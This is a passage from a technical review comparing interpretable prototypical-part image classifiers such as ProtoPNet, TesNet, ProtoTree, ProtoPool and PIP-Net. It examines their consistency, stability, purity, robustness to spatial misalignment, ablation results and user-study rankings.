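The way the regions were drawn may also contribute. Upsampling normally gives ProtoTree a single compact blob, whereas ProtoPNet's map can mark several areas. If Davoodi and colleagues kept this difference in their outlines, ProtoTree's regions would look tidier regardless of what its prototypes had learned. They also cropped the bird photographs, which leaves less background for a region to cover. On full photographs, upsampling had often placed ProtoTree's prototypes on the background.

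In a more direct test, judges would see the ten best patches of each prototype at once and say whether the patches show the same part of the bird or car. If ProtoTree dropped below ProtoPNet, the number of pictures would probably be the cause. Redrawing the same patches with PRP would show how much of the preference came from the outlines.

These preferences don't measure faithfulness. A judge sees the outlined region but not the pixels that produced the similarity score, and would give the same answer if the network had relied on something else. If someone replaced every prototype picture with a neat crop of a bird's head, the preference scores would probably rise while the explanations became false. HIVE's tasks instead measure whether an explanation helps people recognize a correct prediction. A faithful explanation could fail that test if the network's reasons for a wrong prediction looked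 as convincing as its reasons for a right one.

### Human studies that include PIP-Net

No study with human judges has compared PIP-Net with all four of the other networks. The studies that include it come from researchers introducing their own methods.

Pach and colleagues modelled their user study on HIVE. They selected CUB photographs that both PIP-Net and LucidPPN classified correctly, and showed participants the two most probable species for each, with the associated prototypes. Participants identified the correct species more often with LucidPPN's explanations than with PIP-Net's. Since both networks had classified every photograph correctly, this difference concerns how well the explanations separated two similar birds. It does not show which network's explanations were more faithful.

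In the small CUB study described with the purity results, participants judged whether PIP-Net prototypes were consistent, which is closer to the test ProtoTree needs. It covered only the most visually divided prototypes, so it can't show how people would judge a typical one. Michalski and colleagues, who ran the study, nevertheless write that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that lack a clear concept.

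## Which design choices went with better scores

TesNet has higher consistency than ProtoPNet, and its matches change less when the rest of the photograph changes. But the two networks differ in their similarity function, loss terms and training settings, so comparing their scores cannot show which difference explains TesNet's better results. To find out, researchers can run an *ablation*, in which they remove or replace one component, retrain the network with everything else unchanged, and score it again. Few ablations of the five networks include scores for the explanations, and some of those that do changed several components at once.

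### Inner product or distance

Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's two special losses, one for right angles and one for subspace separation, to find out why outside changes affect its matches so little. The table gives the results on CUB with ResNet-34. Lower is better in the first three numeric columns.

| Version of TesNet | Location change (%) | Rank change | Activation change (%) | Accuracy (%) |
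|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 81.6 |
| Without the right-angle term | 16.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 80.0 |
| Without either term | 15.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 80.6 |

The best match loses slightly less of its score without the special terms, so those terms do not explain TesNet's robustness. All three versions use the same similarity formula, so their activation changes can be compared with each other, unlike those of ProtoPNet and TesNet.

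Sacha and colleagues infer by elimination that the inner product is responsible. They did not train a ProtoPNet with an inner product or a TesNet with L2 distance. The networks also differed in their training settings, since each followed its original procedure.

Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, replaced the similarity function directly. They compared L2 distance with cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors after each has been scaled to length one:

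$$\cos(z,p)=\frac{z^{\top}p}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Unlike TesNet's inner product, cosine similarity also ignores the length of the grid vector.

The researchers tuned each version with an automated search over learning rates, loss weights and other settings. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* lists these CUB accuracies for the models that did best on validation images. The first number in each cell is for L2 distance and the second is for cosine similarity.

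| Network | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.2 / 78.6 | 84.5 / 86.5 | 69.2 / 73.4 |
| TesNet | 74.0 / 77.4 | 86.3 / 86.2 | 66.0 / 72.5 |
| ProtoTree | 40.5 / 64.2 | 73.6 / 82.5 | 12.4 / 57.0 |

Cosine similarity is more accurate than L2 distance in eight of the nine cells and nearly equal in the ninth. The size of the gain depends partly on the limited search. ProtoTree with L2 distance and VGG-19 reached 12.4%, far below the 68.7% that Huang and colleagues obtained with the same kind of backbone, so it evidently failed to train properly. Moffett and colleagues present the comparison as a test of how easily each version can be tuned, not of the best accuracy it can reach. They used a much shorter training schedule than the original ProtoPNet, and note that the long schedule probably helped L2 distance work.

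ProtoPNet's accuracy also rose on Stanford Cars, from 79.8% to 84.5% with DenseNet-161, from 65.5% to 77.9% with ResNet-50 and from 80.0% to 82.3% with VGG-19. These results come from a public copy of the dataset with known labeling errors, because the original was no longer available.

Part of the gain comes from scaling the vectors to length one. For two such vectors, the squared distance is $2-2\cos(z,p)$, so the closest grid vector also has the highest cosine similarity. Moffett and colleagues therefore trained a third version of ProtoPNet that scales the vectors but keeps the logarithm of the distances. With DenseNet-161, it reached 77.8%, recovering 8.6 of the 9.4 points between the L2 and cosine versions. With ResNet-50, it recovered 1.3 of 2.0 points, but with VGG-19 it reached only 67.3%, below the ordinary L2 version. Any remaining difference must come from the shape of the score,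 which affects both the gradients during training and the class totals.

These results cover accuracy and the number of prototypes, not whether the explanations are coherent or faithful. The appendix does plot consistency and stability for many tuned ProtoPNets. With either similarity function, more accurate models tended to be more consistent, as Huang and colleagues claimed. But they also tended to be less stable, even with cosine similarity. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, which explores a wider range of formulations, also focuses on predictive performance.

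During projection, several prototypes can move to the same training patch and become duplicates. After removing duplicates, the L2 ProtoPNets in the ablation had between 1,682 and 2,134 prototypes, and the cosine versions had between 809 and 1,062. If an evaluator leaves duplicates in, one consistent patch can count several times in the consistency score. The score is then based on fewer independent prototypes than the nominal 2,000, so its sampling error is larger than it would be with 2,000 independent prototypes.

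### Scoring each class with its own prototypes

Huang and colleagues improved ProtoPNet in three steps and scored each step on their benchmark's five backbones. Each cell gives consistency and then stability on CUB, in percent.

| Version | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 15.1 / 53.8 | 28.3 / 56.7 | 31.6 / 60.4 | 24.9 / 58.9 | 21.2 / 58.2 |
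| Revised baseline | 52.9 / 66.3 | 50.7 / 65.7 | 44.6 / 56.9 | 52.9 / 59.1 | 56.3 / 61.5 |
| + score aggregation | 67.5 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 68.4 | 50.4 / 60.5 | 65.3 / 61.5 | 70.0 / 66.6 |
| + feature alignment | 70.6 / 72.1 | 62.1 / 70.8 | 56.5 / 63.5 | 68.1 / 67.6 | 72.0 / 71.8 |

The first step brings the largest gain in consistency on every backbone, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The revised baseline uses TesNet's inner product, adds a loss term that pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles, and changes several training settings. The right-angle term is

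$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}}=\sum_{k}\lVert P_kP_k^{\top}-I\rVert^2$$

where the rows of $P_k$ are the prototypes of class $k$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The loss is zero if every prototype has length one and is at a right angle to the others in its class. Huang and colleagues chose the inner product because it widens the gap between strong and weak matches. Their table gives only the combined effect of the three changes, so the 37.8-point rise in consistency on ResNet-34 cannot be credited to any one of them.

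The revised baseline is similar in design to TesNet, but it does not push the subspaces of different classes apart. On ResNet-34, its consistency and stability are each within a point of TesNet's, but on the two DenseNets its consistency is 6 to 10 points lower. This suggests that the components the two models share account for much of TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet, but the comparison doesn't show how much is due to the inner product and how much to the right angles.

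*Score aggregation* changes only the last layer. In ProtoPNet, a prototype's score can affect every species' total. Huang and colleagues give the example of a chipping sparrow prototype that tends to match the wing. The field sparrow has almost the same wing, so training pushes the prototype to match the wing on one species and ignore it on the other. They also found that tuning ProtoPNet's last layer can make some weights between a prototype and its own species negative, so a good match lowers that species' score.

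With score aggregation, the total for class $k$ uses only the prototypes in that class, $\mathcal{P}_k$:

$$\text{total}_k=\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_k}\tilde w_p\,g_p(x),\qquad \tilde w_p=\frac{e^{w_p}}{\sum_{q\in\mathcal{P}_k}e^{w_q}}$$

Here $g_p(x)$ is the prototype's highest similarity score in photograph $x$, and $w_p$ is a learned number. The weights $\tilde w_p$ are positive and add up to one, so a stronger match always raises the total for the prototype's own species without changing the totals for the others. A list of a species' ten prototypes therefore accounts for its entire total.

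This step raises consistency by 5.8 to 14.6 points and stability by 2.4 to 5.1 points across all five backbones. It is a much cleaner ablation than the first step. The step also makes prototypes of different species more alike, as expected from the sparrow example. With DenseNet-121, the average number of similar prototypes from other classes (cosine similarity above 0.6) rises from 6.2 to 11.8. Score aggregation removes only part of the conflict, because the training loss still includes the term that pushes an image's grid vectors away from other classes' prototypes.

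### Keeping deep features in place

The last step, *shallow-deep feature alignment*, addresses the assumption that a position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph. Early layers of the backbone have small receptive fields, so they preserve location well. Huang and colleagues use them to guide the last layer.

They first rearrange the early feature map so that it has the same number of positions as the last one. For each map, they then compute the cosine similarity between every pair of positions. A 7-by-7 grid gives a table of 49 by 49 values. If two positions on the wing look alike in the early layer and differ from a position in the sky, the last layer should keep roughly the same pattern. The loss is

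$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\left(\left|t^{\text{deep}}_{ij}-t^{\text{shallow}}_{ij}\right|-\gamma,\,0\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of positions, $t_{ij}$ is the similarity between positions $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma=0.1$ is a difference that the loss tolerates. The early layer's table serves as a fixed target, so this loss trains the deep features to follow the shallow ones and not the reverse.

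Feature alignment adds 2.0 to 6.1 points of consistency and 2.2 to 6.1 points of stability. These gains are small compared with the module's effect on the feature map. On ResNet-34, Huang and colleagues' measure of agreement between the two similarity tables rises from 12.4% to 70.8%, but consistency rises by only 3.1 points. Poor spatial correspondence may be a minor cause of inconsistency, or the part-based scores may be too coarse to show the improvement, since a 72-pixel box can contain the same part before and after a small correction.

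The spatial misalignment test would be a more direct check of whether feature alignment works as intended. If it does, pixels outside the highlighted region should have less influence on the match. Agreement between similarity tables does not guarantee this, because a deep layer could reproduce an early layer's similarity pattern and still depend on distant pixels.

### Training with parts of the photograph hidden

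Sacha and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the influence of outside pixels, both of which leave the architecture unchanged.

*Masking augmentation* alters half the training images. It picks one to six rectangles at random positions, each with sides between a tenth and a half of the image's width and height. It adds noise to each rectangle, fills it with gray or replaces it with random noise. The network has to recognize birds with parts of the picture hidden, which should discourage prototypes from depending on the whole scene.

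The *alignment loss* targets the highlighted region itself and, despite the similar name, has nothing to do with shallow layers. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pass the image through the network and pick a random prototype of the correct class.
2. Enlarge its similarity map and set every pixel outside the top 10% to zero.
3. Pass the masked image through the network and compute the prototype's new similarity map.
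4. Add the difference between the two maps, $\lVert s-\bar s\rVert_2$, to the training loss.

If only the pixels in the highlighted region matter, the maps should be nearly the same. The second pass makes training about 40% longer on average, while masking augmentation adds little time.

The table shows the activation change, which is the percentage of its score that the best match loses under attack, on average. The alignment loss has a weight of 10, the highest that Sacha and colleagues tried.

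| Network and data | Original | Masking alone | Alignment loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 23.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| TesNet, birds | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| ProtoPool, birds | 11.2 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 28.4 | 28.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| TesNet, cars | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

On birds, masking alone, a simple change to the training images, removes most of ProtoPNet's activation change and raises its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. It also cuts location change, which measures how much the highlighted region moves, from 24.0% to 16.7%. That drop is larger than the difference in location change between the original ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Combining masking with the other method lowers location change to 8.5%.

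The alignment loss can reduce accuracy when its weight is too high. With masking and a weight of 10, ProtoTree's accuracy drops from 82.5% to 72.4%. With a weight of 1, accuracy is 82.9%, and the activation change is even lower, at 1.7%.

The car results are harder to explain. Masking alone had no visible effect on ProtoPNet, whose results on every measure are within half a point of the original network's. Yet adding masking to the alignment loss clearly helped: the attack lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by 10.2 points with the loss alone and by 1.4 points with both. Accidentally leaving masking out of the masking-only training run would produce this pattern, but the paper does not mention such a mistake. Masking alone did work for TesNet on cars.

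A low activation change does not by itself show that a model's matches are robust. In the same results, the alignment loss alone cut ProtoPNet's activation change on cars from 28.4% to 1.7% but raised its rank change from 6.4 to 8.4. The best match lost much less of its score, yet more prototypes from other classes overtook it, possibly because the loss had brought the scores of different prototypes closer together. Adding masking lowered the rank change to 1.2, which is better evidence that the matches had become more robust.

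Greater robustness does not prove that the evidence lies inside the rectangle, because masking could reduce the damage from an attack in two ways. It may teach a prototype to use a smaller area, as Sacha and colleagues intend, or it may make the whole network less sensitive to noise. Deleting the pixels inside the rectangle would help to distinguish the two, because a prototype that had become more local should lose more of its score after training with masking than before it.

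The shape of the mask also affects the scores. Sacha and colleagues tried a smooth version of the alignment loss that dims each pixel according to its similarity instead of masking everything outside the top 10%. Without masking augmentation, it raised TesNet's activation change from 3.4% to between 3.9% and 5.1%, and ProtoTree's from 6.5% to between 8.0% and 10.7%. A smooth mask leaves weakly matching areas partly visible, so the network can probably still use them.

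### Why ProtoPool barely improves

None of these methods lowers ProtoPool's activation change below 8.4%, and its location change stays between 30.0% and 32.4%. The gain is small even though ProtoPool's original location change was the highest of the four networks. Sacha and colleagues suggest that ProtoPool's focal similarity already encourages distinct highlighted regions, but that explanation would fit better if ProtoPool had started with low values.

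Another possible explanation is the formula for focal similarity, which subtracts the map's average from its maximum. Pixels elsewhere in the image can therefore lower the score without weakening the peak. In the ProtoPool paper's example, the score is 5.58 and the average is 0.52. An attack that doubled the average by creating weak matches in the background would lower that score by 9%. Masking cannot remove this dependence on the average.

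This assumes that the benchmark attacks ProtoPool's focal score and not the plain maximum. Recording changes in the maximum and the average separately would show how much each contributes to the loss. If the average accounts for most of it, the match in the rectangle is sounder than ProtoPool's activation change suggests, but the rectangle doesn't fully explain the score.

### Making channels compete

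Like PIP-Net, *OPAL* combines a softmax across channels with max pooling, but its network gives each bird species five channels of its own and compares the resulting scores with a fixed vector for each class. When the researchers removed the softmax and replaced max pooling with averaging, accuracy on CUB fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%. No ablation of PIP-Net itself has isolated the effect of its softmax or its max pooling.

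This ablation removes both components at once, so it can't show whether the loss of consistency comes from the pooling, the softmax or both. Average pooling could contribute because every position affects the class score and training does less to make the highest point in a map meaningful.

A second experiment removes only the softmax and measures how often the five prototypes of a class peak at the same position. The collapse score is

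$$\text{collapse}=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct positions}-1}{\text{number of prototypes}-1}$$

A value of 0% means all five prototypes peak at different positions, and 100% means they all peak at the same one. Removing the softmax raises the average from 1.7% to 77.3% on birds and from 1.4% to 78.7% on cars. At 77.3%, the five prototypes peak at fewer than two distinct positions on average, so an explanation that appears to offer five pieces of evidence mostly repeats one or two.

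The consistency score might not detect this failure, because five prototypes that always peaked on the head would each count as consistent. The collapse score can't show whether each prototype stays on the same part, since five prototypes can shift between parts from image to image and still peak in different places within each image. The softmax result is therefore evidence about how varied the prototypes' locations are. Unlike the consistency score, the collapse score needs no part labels and is available for cars.

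*OPAL* also varies the number of prototypes per class. Accuracy on CUB is 81.3% with one prototype, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten. With ten, most prototypes in the example images still mark informative regions, but a few mark the background. ProtoPNet and TesNet both use ten per class, so some of their inconsistent prototypes may be surplus. Retraining them with five and scoring consistency again would test this.

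For PIP-Net's other distinctive choice, its self-supervised losses, the best evidence remains the HComP-Net ablation described with the purity results.

### Sharing prototypes between species

Many birds have similar wings, so their classes could share one wing prototype. The evidence that sharing prototypes improves explanations is mixed. ProtoPool is more consistent than ProtoPNet but has lower purity, while ProtoTree does worse than ProtoPNet on both measures and PIP-Net does better on both. This evidence comes entirely from comparisons between whole networks, and each of these three also changes the similarity function, the way scores reach the classes, or both.

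Comparing ProtoPShare with ProtoPNet comes closest to isolating the effect of sharing prototypes, because ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes in a trained ProtoPNet. The two have almost the same purity, but in *OPAL*'s comparison ProtoPShare has about a third of ProtoPNet's consistency and slightly higher stability. They may also have had different backbones, so sharing may not be the only difference between them.

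The scoring rules add to the uncertainty, since the consistency benchmark tests a ProtoPool prototype on only one of the species that share it.

The results with score aggregation are indirect evidence for letting species use similar prototypes. Score aggregation eased the competition between classes, and their prototypes then became more alike and more consistent. Each species still had its own prototypes, so the gain in consistency did not require sharing them between species.

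A controlled test would train ProtoPool twice with the same backbone and focal similarity, once with its shared pool and once with separate prototypes for each species. It would then score every prototype on photographs from all the species that use it. Comparing the two versions would show whether sharing or something else explains ProtoPool's higher consistency.

### The evidence for each choice

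All figures in the table are for CUB. Ranges cover the backbones tested, and changes are in percentage points unless an arrow shows the values before and after.

| Design choice | Kind of evidence | Size of effect | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity instead of L2 distance in ProtoPNet | direct replacement, with separate tuning | +2.0 to +9.4 | accuracy |
| TesNet's two special losses | ablation | 3.4% → 1.6% when removed | activation change |
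| Inner product, right-angle loss and new settings | three changes made together | +13.0 to +37.8; −3.5 to +12.5 | consistency; stability |
| Score aggregation | ablation on five backbones | +5.8 to +14.6; +2.4 to +5.1 | consistency; stability |
| Shallow-deep feature alignment | ablation, after score aggregation | +2.0 to +6.1; +2.2 to +6.1 | consistency; stability |
| Masking augmentation | ablation in four networks | ProtoPNet 23.7% → 5.0%; TesNet 3.4% → 0.1%; ProtoTree 6.5% → 2.5%; ProtoPool 11.2% → 9.3% | activation change |
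| Alignment loss, weight 10 | ablation in four networks | ProtoPNet 23.7% → 2.9%; TesNet 3.4% → 2.3%; ProtoTree 6.5% → 5.6%; ProtoPool 11.2% → 8.9% | activation change |
| Channel softmax and max pooling | both removed together from OPAL | −10.2; −10.8 | consistency; stability |
| Channel softmax alone | ablation of OPAL | 1.7% → 77.3% when removed | prototypes peaking at the same position |
| Sharing prototypes between species | whole networks only | no consistent direction | consistency; purity |

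## How far the ranking depends on metric, backbone and protocol

No single study has scored all five networks. The table below ranks them by their scores in separate comparisons, where 1 is best and a dash marks a network the researchers did not test. The judges' preferences cover cars and ImageNet classes as well as birds, and the single deletion score comes from the synthetic FunnyBirds images. All other rows are for CUB.

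| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | TesNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, five backbones | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Stability, ResNet-34 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Consistency and stability, mixed origins | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 1 | *OPAL* |
| Purity | 2 | 4 | – | 3 | 1 | Nauta and colleagues |
| Location change | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | Sacha and colleagues |
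| Activation change | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | Sacha and colleagues |
| Rank change | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | Sacha and colleagues |
| Accuracy change | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | Sacha and colleagues |
| Prototypes that judges preferred | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | Davoodi and colleagues |
| Matches that judges preferred | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | Davoodi and colleagues |
| Participants picking the right species | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | Kim and colleagues |
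| Single deletion | 1 | – | – | – | 2 | Opłatek and colleagues; *Tell me why* |

TesNet ranks first in seven of its eight rows and second in the other. ProtoPool ranks first, second, third or fourth, depending on the row. TesNet and PIP-Net never appear in the same row.

### Agreement between consistency and misalignment

Huang and colleagues and Sacha and colleagues scored the same four networks, so we can measure how well their rankings agree. Kendall's tau does this by checking every pair of networks. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same network ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n$ networks,

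$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table below lists the six pairs formed by the four networks, with the more consistent network first in each. "Same" means that this network also does better on the misalignment measure. The tau values are new calculations from the published scores, and none of the studies reports them.

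| Pair | Location change | Activation change | Rank change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet, ProtoPool | same | same | same |
| TesNet, ProtoPNet | same | same | same |
| TesNet, ProtoTree | same | same | same |
| ProtoPool, ProtoPNet | reversed | same | same |
| ProtoPool, ProtoTree | reversed | reversed | same |
| ProtoPNet, ProtoTree | same | reversed | reversed |
| **Tau** | **0.33** | **0.33** | **0.67** |

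With four networks, the rankings can be compared only coarsely, because swapping two neighbors changes tau by 0.33. A random order would reach a tau of at least 0.33 in 9 of 24 cases and at least 0.67 in 4 of 24.

The agreement also comes mostly from TesNet. Without it, tau falls to −0.33 for location change and activation change and to 0.33 for rank change. TesNet is therefore the best of the four on both benchmarks, but the results give little support to any particular order of the other three.

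ProtoTree's position is especially uncertain. Its rank change of 12.7 is within the spread of ProtoPNet's 13.5 ± 3.1, and putting ProtoPNet ahead would raise tau for that measure to 1. The choice of backbone matters just as much. Sacha and colleagues' ProtoTree probably used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, while their other networks used ResNet-34. With consistency scores for those same backbones, ProtoTree has 16.4% and ProtoPNet 15.1%, so they change places, and tau becomes 0 for location change, 0.67 for activation change and 1 for rank change. All three values change because of a difference of 1.3 percentage points, which is well within sampling error for ProtoTree's 202 prototypes.

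Low agreement between consistency and misalignment does not necessarily mean that coherence and faithfulness conflict. The three misalignment measures in the table agree no better with one another than with consistency, even though they come from the same attack on the same networks. Tau is 0.33 between location change and activation change, 0 between location change and rank change, and 0.67 between activation change and rank change.

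Part of the problem is that the networks calculate similarity differently, which affects how far a score falls. Comparing versions of one network avoids this. Sacha and colleagues trained ten versions of each network, with different amounts of alignment loss and with or without masking. Across the ten ProtoPNets, tau between location change and activation change is 0.76, counting ties as neither concordant nor discordant. It is 0.67 for TesNet, 0.51 for ProtoTree and 0.22 for ProtoPool, whose location change barely varied. These values suggest that the two measures are more trustworthy for judging a change to one network than for ranking different networks. Because the versions differ only in training, the values don't predict how well the measures would agree on unrelated designs.

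### Why ProtoPool and ProtoPNet change places

ProtoPool is more consistent than ProtoPNet on all five ImageNet backbones, by 4.6 to 23.6 points. ProtoPNet has the higher purity, 0.46 against 0.36 on test images. Both scores measure semantic coherence, so this reversal is harder to explain than a disagreement between two different properties. The protocols differ as follows:

| Setting | Consistency | Purity |
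|---|---|---|
| Area checked | 72-by-72-pixel box, about 10% of the image | 32-by-32-pixel patch, about 2% of the image |
| Photographs | all test photographs of the assigned species, about 29 | ten best matches from any species |
| Part labels | 15, with left and right separate | 12, with left and right merged |
| Result for one prototype | pass if its highest share is at least 0.8 | the highest share itself |
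| Result for the network | percentage of prototypes that pass | average share |
| Probable backbones | the same for both networks | ResNet-34 for ProtoPNet, iNaturalist ResNet-50 for ProtoPool |

The backbones are unlikely to be the cause. Huang and colleagues also scored ProtoPool with an iNaturalist ResNet-50, and its consistency was 34.6%, compared with 15.1% for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34. ProtoPool therefore still leads on consistency with the backbones that the purity comparison probably used.

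Consistency uses a threshold and purity uses an average, so they can rank two networks differently. Suppose half of one network's prototypes have a share of 0.9 and the other half have a share of 0, while every prototype in a second network has a share of 0.6. The first network scores higher on consistency (50% against 0%) but has a lower average share (0.45 against 0.60). ProtoPool could lead on consistency and trail on purity for this reason if its prototypes were more sharply divided into good and bad ones.

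The purity scores show no sign of such a division. Their standard deviation across prototypes is 0.21 for ProtoPool and 0.22 for ProtoPNet. A purity of 0.8 is 2.1 standard deviations above ProtoPool's average but only 1.5 above ProtoPNet's. Unless the two distributions have very different shapes, ProtoPNet would still have led if Nauta and colleagues had counted the prototypes above 0.8 instead of averaging the scores.

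The size of the area could matter more. If the part centers were spread evenly over the photograph, a randomly placed 72-pixel box would contain about 1.5 of the 15 parts, and a 32-pixel patch about 0.24 of the 12. When a prototype lands near a labeled point but not on it, the larger box is therefore much more likely to include that point. This would favor ProtoPool if its prototypes tend to land further from the labeled points than ProtoPNet's do, but the studies do not report those distances.

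The choice of photographs is still the most likely cause, because moving from the consistency rule to the purity rule should help ProtoPNet and hurt ProtoPool. The purity rule takes a prototype's ten best matches, which mainly removes weak matches in awkward photographs for ProtoPNet but brings in photographs of the other species that share the prototype for ProtoPool.

Researchers could test these explanations without retraining by scoring the same ProtoPNet and ProtoPool networks with both box sizes, both sets of photographs and both ways of combining the shares, which gives eight scores per network. If ProtoPNet moved ahead whenever the photographs came from any species, the assignment rule would be responsible. Publishing each prototype's highest share would also let readers apply thresholds other than 0.8.

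ProtoTree is useful for comparing the two benchmarks because both scored it on its strongest matches from any species, using 30 photographs in one and ten in the other. It comes last in both, even though they use different areas and thresholds. However, badly placed regions could have lowered both scores.

### Backbone effects and training runs

We can see whether the choice of network matters more than the choice of backbone by comparing how much each changes a score. The table gives the range of a network's scores across backbones and the gaps between networks adjacent in the ranking, from best to worst. For consistency and stability, the gaps are between averages over the five ImageNet backbones. The purity gaps use the ResNet versions on training images, and the misalignment gaps use Sacha and colleagues' main results.

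| Score | Effect of changing the backbone | Gaps between neighboring networks |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (points) | 11.5 to 16.5, depending on the network | 16.1, 14.5, 7.4 |
| Stability (points) | 6.6 to 9.3, depending on the network | 4.4, 1.4, 34.0 |
| Purity | 0.29 for PIP-Net | 0.19, 0.09, 0.22 |
| Location change (points) | 6.1 for ProtoPNet, 1.0 for TesNet | 8.0, 3.7, 4.1 |
| Activation change (points) | 16.7 for ProtoPNet, 2.4 for TesNet | 3.1, 4.7, 12.5 |
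| Rank change | 12.3 for ProtoPNet, 2.0 for TesNet | 1.6, 8.2, 0.8 |

Changing the backbone can shift most scores by as much as the gap between adjacent networks in the ranking. The main exception is ProtoTree's stability score, which is 34 points below the next network's.

The consistency order depends less on the backbone than these ranges suggest. Each network has five scores, one per backbone, so any two networks can be compared in 25 combinations. ProtoPool beats ProtoPNet in all 25, TesNet beats ProtoPool in 24, and ProtoPNet beats ProtoTree in 20. Comparing results from different ImageNet backbones by mistake would therefore usually still give the right order, though not the right gap. On stability, ProtoPNet beats ProtoPool in 9 of the 25 combinations, so their order is weak evidence of a difference between the two designs.

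Training the same network again also changes its scores. Huang and colleagues averaged their own model's results over four runs, but do not say that they did so for the older networks. Their experiments with combined models give some indirect evidence, because a combination's consistency should be the average of its members' scores. For ProtoPool with the iNaturalist ResNet-50, consistency is 34.6% with one model, 34.3% with three and 34.4% with five. For ProtoTree, it is 16.4%, 17.2% and 16.8%. These small differences suggest that random variation in training does not explain most of the gaps in consistency, at least with this backbone. ProtoTree's stability varies slightly more, between 18.4% and 19.8%, and this range is as large as the average gap in stability between ProtoPNet and ProtoPool.

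Researchers also choose the number of prototypes. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* states that using more than three per class would increase its method's advantage in the interpretability scores. A network's rank can therefore depend on this number even when the metric and backbone stay the same.

### What carries over to Stanford Cars

Evidence from the car photographs supports only parts of the bird ranking:

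| Evidence | Networks tested on cars | Comparison with birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all five, across two studies | same order within each study, but the studies disagree |
| Number of prototypes | all except TesNet | same order |
| Spatial misalignment | ProtoPNet and TesNet | TesNet better on both |
| Deletion test | ProtoPNet and ProtoTree | upsampling worse than SmoothGrad and PRP on both |
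| Consistency, stability and purity | none of the five | unknown |

Even the order by accuracy depends on the study. Nauta and colleagues report the same order on birds and cars, from most to least accurate: ProtoPool, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, ProtoTree, PIP-Net with ResNet-50 and ProtoPNet. Huang and colleagues also report the same order on both datasets, but with ProtoPNet ahead of ProtoTree. Both studies report 86.6% accuracy for ProtoTree on cars, but Nauta and colleagues report 86.1% for ProtoPNet, while Huang and colleagues report 88.8%.

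Explanation size is more consistent across the two datasets. PIP-Net with ConvNeXt has 515 prototypes for cars and 495 for birds, and uses about nine or ten of them per prediction. ProtoTree's most probable path has 8.5 nodes on average for cars and 8.3 for birds. These numbers measure how much a user has to read, but not whether a prototype means the same thing each time it is used.

Labeling car parts would make it possible to measure consistency, but evaluators would have to decide how to treat repeated parts. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, point out that a tire prototype will still have a match if only one of the four tires is masked. If a prototype's best match moved from the front wheel to the rear one, the prototype would still represent a wheel, but the move would increase location change, and the prototype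 would count as inconsistent if the two wheels had separate labels.

### Research on agreement between metrics

Nauta and Seifert's review gives one reason to expect metrics to disagree. It divides the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, the "Co-12", and sorts the available tests by the property they measure. Faithfulness belongs to *correctness*, and robustness to small changes in the image belongs to *continuity*. Purity belongs to *covariate complexity*, or how hard an explanation's features are to understand. *Consistency* means that identical images receive identical explanations, even after the network is retrained with another random seed. Huang and colleagues' benchmark uses the term differently.

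Two tests of the same property can also disagree. The review describes an experiment in which Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped or rotated images and checked which prototypes matched. In ProtoPNet, different prototypes matched afterward, some from other classes, while ProtoTree's path through the tree stayed the same. They concluded that ProtoTree was more robust. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, however, ProtoTree's stability is less than half of ProtoPNet's on every backbone. Both findings can be true, because the experiment recorded which prototypes matched, while the stability score measures where a given prototype matched. A ProtoTree could follow the same path while its highlighted regions moved to other parts of the bird.

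User studies disagree in a similar way. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that users often considered ProtoPool's prototypes more distinctive than ProtoTree's. In the study by Davoodi and colleagues, participants preferred ProtoTree's prototypes in 63.5% of direct comparisons. The first study asked participants how sure they were that a patch helped to identify the object, while the second asked which of two prototypes was better. The studies also used different images, trained networks and ways of drawing the region, so the wording of the question is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

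Nauta and Seifert warn that scores based on annotated data correlate poorly with how people behave in user studies. One of their examples is HIVE, where the accuracy with which heat maps located the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence. Much of this evidence concerns heat maps, so it may not apply to prototypes. Still, the correlation is also low for the four networks that both Davoodi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues evaluated. Kendall's tau between the networks' ranking by consistency and their ranking by judges' preferences is 0 for prototypes and 0.33 for matches.

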